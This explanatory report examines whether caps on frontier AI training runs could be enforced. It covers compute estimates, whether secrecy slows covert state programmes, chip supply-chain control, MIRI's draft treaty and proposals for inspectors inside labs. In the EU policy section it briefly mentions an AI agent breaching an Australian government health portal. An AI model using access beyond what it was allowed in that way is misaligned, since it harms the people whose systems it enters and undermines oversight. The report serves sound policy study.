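# Could limits on large AI training runs be enforced, and how hard is it to build frontier AI in secret?

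## What a limit on training runs would forbid and what enforcing it requires

A limit on training runs would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Supporters want governments to slow or stop the development of stronger AI because they think the strongest systems may soon escape human control or help people make weapons they could not otherwise make. Critics answer that other states, usually named as China, Russia and North Korea, would carry on in secret, so a limit would hold back only the countries that obeyed it. The strength of this objection depends largely on how much computation a forbidden model needs, how many chips it takes to do that computation in a useful time, and whether a state could hide those chips.

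### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each one is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. It begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next fragment of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this for trillions of fragments, many at once. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The developer then freezes the parameters and deploys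 the model. Inference is the running of the finished model to produce answers or actions.

Training a model consists of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Engineers estimate that pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In this field, "compute" means both computing power and the amount of calculation done with it.

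Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and training. Amazon and Anthropic run the centre, which is in New Carlisle, Indiana. It draws about 1.1 gigawatts of electricity and cost about $35 billion.

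The same institute puts the largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, relays a later and higher New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about fifty million times as many as for GPT-1 in 2018. All these numbers are rough. Where developers disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A developer may also have finished a larger run without disclosing it.

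### Why the proposals cap compute

A cap on capability would address the concerns of a limit's supporters more directly than a cap on compute, but it would be very hard to apply, because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its parameters, and tests are possible only after the model exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, judged present techniques for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. It favoured checking compute instead. Frontier training requires compute, and the large buildings full of hardware that provide it are easier to notice than data or algorithms. Inspectors can count the hardware, few companies have enough of it, and governments can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy a file.

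The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, acknowledges in its *Summary* of its research on verification that training compute is a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because the company had found better returns in the stages after pretraining. Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Improvements in method also keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs, so a fixed threshold would gradually allow more capable models.

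A limit would also have to specify which computing counts. Epoch AI's figures cover only the final run that produces a model and leave out the experiments a company uses to learn how to do that run well. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025, the year of the smaller GPT-5 run. A cap on single runs would leave most such experiments legal.

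These errors matter less when the compute threshold (the number of FLOP above which a rule forbids a run or requires it to be declared) is lower. A threshold set at today's frontier would allow a model next year that is just as capable but trained with less compute. A threshold a hundred times lower leaves a margin for some of these errors, but it would also forbid many harmless models, and their number is rising. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

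### How long a forbidden run would take

The time a training run needs follows from four quantities:

time = C / (N × F × u)

Here C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, F is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. u is less than 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

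A draft agreement from MIRI would allow at most 16 H100s in an unmonitored facility. If they ran at half their top speed, together they would perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 4 years, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 2,000 years. The table shows the same calculation for other run sizes and for the New Carlisle site, assuming the whole site worked on one run. It also shows how many H100s could finish each run in 100 days.

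| Size of run | 16 H100s | 700,000 H100-equivalents | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | 48 minutes | 230 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 40 years | 8 hours | 2,300 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 2,000 years | 17 days | 116,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (about GPT-6 Astra) | 4,000 years | 33 days | 231,000 |

Some of the table's assumptions make cheating look harder than it is, and others make it look easier. H100s run about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which would halve all the times in the table. But large clusters often fall short of the assumed 50% utilization, and the formula ignores memory. Training ordinarily needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold a model of roughly 80 billion parameters, well below frontier size. Training a larger model on them would require moving data in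 and out of the chips' memory, which is much slower.

A developer can only partly make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Better chips and methods become available during a long run, so past some length, a project that started later would finish sooner. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Developers who wanted to keep increasing training compute would then need more chips or would have to spread one run over several sites.

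"Training in secret" can mean breaking a cap or matching the frontier, and the last column of the table separates the two. Breaking a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a couple of hundred chips for a few months, or about $7 million of hardware at 2025 prices of around $30,000 per chip. Matching the frontier of 2026 takes more than 200,000 chips and billions of dollars. A low cap is therefore easy to violate in a small way, but the violator gets a model far weaker than those already on sale in 2026. Much of the dispute about enforcement is over whether better methods could make such a run produce something dangerous.

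### What enforcement consists of

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Enforcement also includes responding to violations. For a cap on training runs, the work divides into three tasks.

Enforcement starts with finding undeclared chips, because inspectors cannot check chips whose existence they don't suspect. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres do no AI training and the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Inspectors could count chips on site, or the chips could report their approximate location by exchanging timed signals with distant servers. The second method would need better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

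Enforcement also requires checking what declared chips do, because most chips used for inference can also train models. An owner who says that a building full of them only answers customers' questions may be lying. MIRI's suggestions include logging each chip's activity, rerunning a sample of the logged work on trusted machines, and measuring power use and network traffic from outside. Experts disagree widely on how soon hardware could do such checking between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

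Enforcement also requires the other parties to respond to a violation. They might cut off the violator's supply of chips, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or bomb it, but they might also do nothing. Proof of a covert project (AI development that a state hides from the other parties) may be worth little if it arrives after the project has reached its goal. Success at one enforcement task does not make up for failure at another. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not find a hidden one, and even perfect detection would not deter a violator who expects no consequences.

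### Where policy stands in December 2026

No binding international cap on training runs exists. The best-known legal threshold, in the European Union's AI Act, does not prohibit any training run. When a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and secure the model against theft. Article 55(1)(c) also requires the provider to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this gap partly to doubt about what the reporting duty covers.

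In the United States the argument is mostly about pace. In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask for a cap.

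Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking seriously how hard verification is. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. His follow-up of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a US law that would bar a much stronger new model from helping to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days and would let the government block dangerous training. He calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. One of the most prominent advocates of slowing down therefore accepts much of the critics' case against a limit.

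The opposition comes from several directions. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs only large companies can bear. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him alongside OpenAI's founders, who want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. They note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law, though the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote of a chilly reception outside Anthropic, which describes Sacks better than it describes the rival companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic leads the race its chief executive wants to pace, and argues that an industry should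 not police itself.

Others find the plan too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants a pause in AI research and a negotiated international slowdown. He also favours limits on how much compute companies may use for AI research, which would cover experiments that a cap on single training runs does not.

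Such a negotiation has hardly begun. World leaders called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations in September. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, replied that the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a G-20 agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

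People who have studied the question disagree about whether a cap would work if governments agreed on one. Some think secrecy itself would slow a covert project, because its researchers could not publish, recruit openly or talk to colleagues. Others would rely on controlling the chips, which frontier training needs in large numbers and very few companies can make. Critics expect any limit to fail, because states would have strong reasons to cheat and could do so with less hardware as methods improved.

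## The argument that secrecy would hold back a covert AI programme

The argument that secrecy itself would slow a covert project, and so help a limit to hold, has four steps:

1. Reaching a dangerous level of capability takes ideas from many researchers, and criticism from many more to weed out the bad ideas.
2. A project that has to stay hidden loses touch with most of those people.
3. A covert project is therefore slower and dearer than an open one.
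4. A state that foresees a long, expensive project, with a risk of exposure in every year of it, has less reason to begin. A ban can then deter cheating even when detection is far from certain.

The full argument is a reconstruction from parts that different writers defend. Those writers were mostly arguing about something else, such as whether companies should publish more, and they do not apply the full argument to North Korea, Russia or China. *AI 2040* comes closest to doing so. It is a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China make a deal to delay superintelligence. The forecasters consider a hidden Chinese project, but they expect it to be slow mainly because it would have few chips.

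Several people defend the first step. Rishi Bommasani, quoted in an AIPressRoom article on industry secrecy, says that companies published far more in the late 2010s and credits this openness with the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face and posts there as clem, gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, which Google described openly in 2017. Openness very probably helped, but it is harder to say how much, because faster chips and more data arrived in the same years. Progress also continued after the leading companies began to publish less, a change that Albergotti (2024) was already reporting that February in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*.

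### Bohr's open world and Kantrowitz's weapon

The argument goes back to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the Manhattan Project. In 1944 Bohr tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the atomic bomb was ready. In 1950 he wrote an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world" with free access to information across borders. He expected other countries to build bombs whatever the Americans concealed, so he thought secrecy would add mistrust without preventing an arms race.

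Ashutosh Jogalekar, a science writer who has also criticised AI secrecy in Newsweek, applies this argument to AI. *What Would an AI Treaty Between Countries Look Like?* notes that nine states acquired nuclear weapons despite the secrecy, and that inspections and treaties later helped to cut the world's stockpile from almost 60,000 warheads to about 12,000. This is a good argument for inspection, but it supports less strongly the claim that secrecy slows research, since most of the states that America shut out worked in secret themselves and still got the bomb.

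The claim about the speed of research comes from *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989). Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth who had chaired a large industrial laboratory, took the title from a remark attributed to Bohr, that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness". He granted that openness also helps a country's adversaries, but argued that the country itself gains more.

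Kantrowitz took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that science advances by trial and the elimination of error, and he argued that secrecy damages both. New ideas rarely get a hearing inside a hierarchy, so their inventors usually have to persuade people outside it first, which is much harder when the project is secret. Kantrowitz also distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, in which powerful people have invested prestige or money. Critics in open science attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute becomes political and the side with more influence wins. He expected secrecy to do the most damage to projects that attempt a large advance, because a small one requires little new knowledge and managers can mostly plan it.

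Kantrowitz's main example is cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected to open research on codes by a handful of mathematicians. It feared that the papers would show other countries that their own codes were insecure, and might lead to codes that the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected those countries' best secret research to miss what a small open programme would find. The inference is reasonable, but the example also counts against the second step of the argument, because the NSA was worried that secretive governments would read the papers. Secret research is also sometimes ahead of open research, as when the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

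Kantrowitz compared whole societies over a long peacetime rivalry, and he made an exception for emergencies. He argued that a new organisation whose members come from open science keeps their habits for a while, so secrecy can work well for a short time, as he believed it had in the Second World War. A covert AI project might well fit this exception. Its founders could recruit people trained in open laboratories and give them an urgent goal, and they might need those habits to last only a few years. Kantrowitz did not estimate how long the habits last. He also admitted that researchers, himself included, are biased towards openness, and his essay offers few examples to support his broad claim about secrecy.

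### What a covert project would lose

Kantrowitz thought the most serious loss from secrecy was outside criticism. An AI project can replace some of that criticism by running public tests on its own models and by tracking prediction error during training, which officials cannot easily dismiss. Criticism matters more for decisions that a small experiment cannot settle, such as which of three approaches should get most of the chips for the next six months. An official whose career depends on one approach may keep it going long after an outsider would have called it a failure.

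A secret project also tends to withhold information from its own staff. If each of 1,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be about 63%. Managers respond by dividing the work into compartments and telling each group only what it needs to know, so that any one leak reveals less. This makes it harder to fix a large training run that goes wrong, because the fault may lie in the data, the network design, the chips or the software that connects them, and someone has to see all of these to find it. Managers can relax the compartments, but then each leak does more damage.

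Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. As Kantrowitz put it, publication is the route to all rewards in academic science, and a covert project cannot let its scientists publish. It also cannot advertise or hire freely abroad. If it hires well-known people, others may notice their absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

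Commercial developers also get help from people who are not researchers. Customers find faults that tests missed, and their payments fund the next model. Chip makers send engineers when hardware fails. A covert project would have no paying customers, and it would struggle to get help from the manufacturer if it had smuggled its chips.

Secrecy would hold back some states more than others. China has a large AI industry that could go on selling permitted models under a cap, and a hidden project could draw staff, code and customer data from it. North Korea has no comparable industry and would have to rely on a much smaller pool of people. Russia is somewhere between the two. The argument is therefore least convincing for China, whose covert project would worry the other parties most.

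### A secret project can still read

The argument's main weakness is that its second step is only partly true, because secrecy stops information from leaving a project but not from coming in. A covert team can't ask outsiders questions or have them criticise its work, but it can still use the papers, code and finished models they publish.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how useful such reading can be. In 2021, Tim Dettmers, a researcher in Seattle, published a way to train and run models on less powerful hardware. *The Manhattan Project Was Secret. Should America's AI Work Be Too?* (Mims, 2025) reports that Dettmers later found that DeepSeek had cited this paper. DeepSeek was not secret, but a secret team could have read the same paper. DeepSeek then published methods of its own. *When the Commons Disappears* (Talisman) recounts that DeepSeek's 2024 papers explained how to cut the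 memory a model uses to keep track of the text in front of it by 93%, and how to train a frontier-scale model with faster, less precise 8-bit numbers. Both methods would be useful to a project that is short of chips.

A covert project could also start from an existing open model, whose parameters anyone can download. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a common estimate that open models are three to six months behind the best closed models. The project could train such a model further and use copies of it as programmers and reviewers. Copies don't need to be recruited and are much less likely than people to defect, but they use chips that the project may want for training.

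However, some knowledge does not spread easily. *AI 2040* argues that new network designs and training procedures do, because a reader can copy them from a description, but that huge libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, software fitted closely to particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale spread much less. A covert team would have to reproduce these itself, and would face the full disadvantages of secrecy in doing so.

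### Three rules for publication

How far the conclusion follows therefore depends on what everyone else is allowed to publish. A simple formula makes the dependence visible:

time = (1 − f) × W / (n × e)

W is the research still needed to reach the forbidden capability, in researcher-years. f is the share of that research that people outside the covert project do and publish, n is the number of researchers in the project, and e is their productivity relative to that of researchers who work openly. In an invented example, W is 10,000, n is 500, and secrecy halves productivity, so e is 0.5. The formula leaves out chips.

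| Share of the work that others publish | Time if secrecy cost nothing | Time at half productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 67% | 7 years | 13 years |
| None | 20 years | 40 years |

Secrecy doubles the time in every row, which adds two years in the first row and twenty in the last. When others publish less, a covert project has to do more of the work itself, so the same doubling adds more years.

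**Open research continues.** If only training runs were capped, researchers could still experiment below the threshold and publish the results, so f would probably be high and secrecy would slow a covert project relatively little. It would still slow the project somewhat, because the frontier companies already keep much of their work to themselves, as Bengio and Stix (2025) complain in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*. A cap would also stop lawful developers from learning and publishing what goes wrong in runs above the threshold, so the covert team would have to learn this alone.

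**If publication ended everywhere**, the argument would be at its strongest, since f would fall towards zero, but this would be hard to achieve. Governments have had far less success controlling exports of software and data than of physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026). *AI 2040* considers confining researchers and auditors to a guarded data centre with no outside communication, and still guesses that about 14% of new algorithmic progress would leak. Papers and models already released would also remain in circulation.

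Ending publication also weakens the fourth step. A slow project would lose a race, but under a worldwide halt its law-abiding competitors stop advancing, so even a slow covert project will eventually pass them. A state might accept ten years of delay to gain a lead that no one else could lawfully challenge.

The argument that secrecy would hold back a covert project mostly fails if a treaty makes research public, because the project can then use the published ideas. *AI 2040* recommends such a treaty in its Plan A. The US and China would move frontier research into jointly monitored data centres and publish nearly all algorithms, code and experimental results, while keeping the models' parameters and much of the training data inside. Anyone could buy time on the machines to run experiments. *AI 2040* estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach covert projects, and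 says that the plan does not try to prevent this.

Plan A relies on chips instead, so its regulators would steer developers towards progress that comes from larger monitored training runs, which a covert team cannot copy just by reading about it. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the forecasters' estimate that a project with the 1.5% of chips inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

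Given this leak, the plan needs a strong reason to publish, and Cotra (2026) offers one from experience in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and had just led an assessment of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk, so it could not make open requests, such as asking for a detailed description of the training process. The companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. Cotra argues that if all research were public, outsiders could find dangers they had not known to ask about. They could also check directly whether a company was following a rule, and researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and the motive, would do much of this checking.

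Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the US would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a narrower system of outside audits. If the treaty collapsed, nobody could withdraw the published research, and many more states and companies would be able to use it. *AI 2040* accepts the help that publication would give covert projects because it treats badly informed regulation as the greater danger.

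### Delay or prevention

The claim that secrecy would hold back a covert programme could mean that secrecy would delay it or that secrecy would prevent it from succeeding. None of the three rules supports the stronger claim. Lower productivity lengthens a project without stopping it, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons. The distinction matters for verification because, if secrecy did prevent success, inspectors could concentrate on declared data centres and would hardly need to look for hidden ones.

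The claim that secrecy causes delay is easier to defend, and delay gives inspectors more time. If they have a chance q of finding a project in any one year, their chance of finding it within T years is 1 − (1 − q)^T. To catch nine in ten projects that take four years, they need a 44% chance each year. For projects that take thirteen years they need 16%, and for forty years 6%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the chance of finding a project each year is independent of the years before. In practice, the projects that inspectors can find may come to light early, and the rest may be as well hidden in their tenth year as in their first.

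So delay lowers the standard that verification must meet, but a state that expects to stay hidden may still think a covert project worthwhile. To be worthwhile, the project would also have to finish while the agreement was still in force. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, so a covert project that needed ten would have outlived it.

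## The argument that control of chips makes a limit enforceable

Keeping a project secret would probably delay it but not stop it, so most people who think a limit could hold would enforce it by controlling chips. If the parties to an agreement know where nearly all AI chips are, a state that wants to cheat must build its own chip industry or rely on the chips it managed to hide.

MIRI's draft treaty, the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040*, and a plan to put foreign inspectors inside AI companies all build on this idea. They differ on much else, including whether governments should ban AI research, make companies publish it, or monitor it.

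### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. All of these companies except Huawei send most of their designs to a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the paper that contains MIRI's draft, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips (the processors that do the arithmetic) at about 90%. Most AI chips come from one family of manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. Samsung and Intel have the nearest rival factories, and SMIC is the leading manufacturer in China.

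TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company and the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use light of very short wavelength to print finer circuit patterns on silicon than older machines can easily produce. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC does much of the packaging that joins memory to processor, and firms such as Foxconn build the finished chips into servers.

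Inspectors could therefore monitor most of the world's supply of AI chips at a fairly small number of plants. At least for now, they could also tell AI chips apart from the phone processors made on some of the same production lines, because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and large blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices.

Electricity use is a second way to find large clusters. The New Carlisle data centre draws about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 231,000 H100s that could match GPT-6 Astra's training in 100 days would draw about 360 megawatts, roughly what 300,000 American homes use. The 230 H100s that could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would draw about 360 kilowatts, less than many ordinary commercial buildings use. Power use can therefore reveal an attempt to match the frontier, but it is little help in detecting a small violation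 of a low cap.

Control of the supply chain constrains some countries more than others. North Korea and Russia cannot make competitive AI chips and would have to smuggle them or rent them abroad. China can make some, but the US House Select Committee on competition with China judges that Chinese factories still cannot produce frontier chips in the numbers or of the quality Beijing wants, and that Chinese developers depend partly on foreign cloud computing. Other states can restrict China's imports of chips and machinery without its consent, but they need its consent to send inspectors to count the chips leaving SMIC's plants. All three proposals therefore centre on an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

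### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft begins with a promise not to develop artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the remaining articles restrict things that inspectors can count or observe.

Article III would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, which could take new decisions only if both agreed. Either country could veto a decision of the technical body that ran the inspections. In an emergency the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan is a difficulty because TSMC is there and Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan does not count as a party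 to that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement that includes the United States.

Article IV sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing.
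- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

Some models already in use when MIRI wrote the draft, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, took more compute to train than the ceiling allows. MIRI set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and to leave a margin for better training methods. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Without it, a developer could download an existing model that exceeds the main ceiling and keep training it. The draft also counts an operation on low-precision numbers as a full operation, so developers could not reduce a run's counted compute by lowering the precision.

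Article V would require each party to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in its territory and bring it into a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Chips count as a cluster if they share a building or a fast network connection. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That many chips, using 8-bit arithmetic, would need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP.

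Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Governments would update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. They would also have to count broken chips as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed. Otherwise, a government could report a shipment as scrap and install it somewhere else.

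The paper argues that finding old chips matters even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hundred thousand missing chips can do the same training run whether they are 5% of the world's stock or 0.5%. The authors expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 to be perhaps quite hard to find.

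Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their declared site, beginning with the makers of memory and processors. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could buy chips from each other fairly freely, but selling chipmaking machinery would need the Council's consent. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could supply a country for many years after that country left the agreement. States outside the agreement could normally buy neither chips nor machinery, which would give them a reason to join.

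Under Article VII, inspectors would stay at the declared sites and check what the chips are doing. If they couldn't tell whether a group of chips was doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch it off. The agreement could therefore start before good monitoring technology exists, but the worse the technology, the more of these expensive chips would sit idle.

### Limits on research

MIRI also wants to restrict research, because a cap on compute weakens as methods improve. Its paper uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ / 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could finish that training in about three days without breaking any rule.

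Article VIII therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many unmonitored sites, on alternatives to machine learning, and on more efficient chips or better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Officials could enforce these rules by interviewing people who used to do restricted research, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. They also concede that restricting research is normally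 a bad idea.

The hardware argument supports this part of the draft much less than the rest. Chips have serial numbers and draw power, but a few people can work on an algorithm with a small, legal cluster and leave little for an inspector to find. The ban would probably still slow progress considerably, because most researchers want legal jobs and would stop, but inspectors could not establish that everyone had stopped.

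To catch violations that routine checks miss, the draft relies partly on whistleblowers, who would get legal protection, incentives and confidential ways to report. It also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a place that another party suspects. The Executive Council would approve these inspections, and Article III requires the council's members to agree on new decisions. If that rule covered challenge inspections, the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model here, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

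Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that the whole package would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. At the rate of improvement they give, 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2026 can train a model about as capable as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could a year earlier, so the ceiling already needs to be lower to give the same protection.

The draft also leaves a short breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to get from starting to cheat to the forbidden capability. A party that threw out the inspectors would still have its data centres and could begin training at once. The authors acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories might stretch breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of today's AI, so they chose to keep the chips and accept the risk. If a party did break out, the others could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to destroying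 its chips.

### Inspectors inside the companies

MIRI's draft concentrates on chips and restricts what people may do with them. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, focuses on AI companies instead. Their proposal, which they call whole-lab inspection, would place American inspectors inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones.

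The inspectors could read but not change the company's messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips were doing. They could also walk through offices and data centres, examine equipment and question staff. According to the proposal, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, so letting inspectors read the records would mostly mean sharing access to existing systems. AI agents could flag suspicious activity in the records for people to review.

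Such access would allow finer rules than a cap on compute. For example, governments could forbid AI systems from doing AI research on their own, and inspectors would check this by looking first at the jobs that used the most computing power. Governments could also limit how long agents work without supervision, or allow further training for medicine but not for general programming. Such rules would cover the experiments that a cap on single runs misses.

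Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown need not wait for better monitoring devices, because ordinary auditing is enough if governments let inspectors look at the work itself. They are replying to people who say it must wait, because states will accept monitoring only if it protects their secrets, and devices that protect secrets cannot yet withstand a government determined to tamper with them. Such a government could extract the cryptographic keys from a chip or use a laser to alter its memory.

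The problem then becomes that inspectors would see trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals already get them. Employees change jobs, publish papers and describe breakthroughs on company message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. This is partly convincing, but a spy usually gets fragments, whereas an inspector would have an organised, current record of everything. China would also learn more from the inspections than the United States would, for as long as American companies led.

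The proposal compares itself to the arms treaties under which American and Russian inspectors entered each other's bases to count warheads. Those inspections show that rivals will admit inspectors to very sensitive places, but the hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. Under whole-lab inspection, a lab could not hide its training methods in the same way, because inspectors have to see a method to tell whether it is legal.

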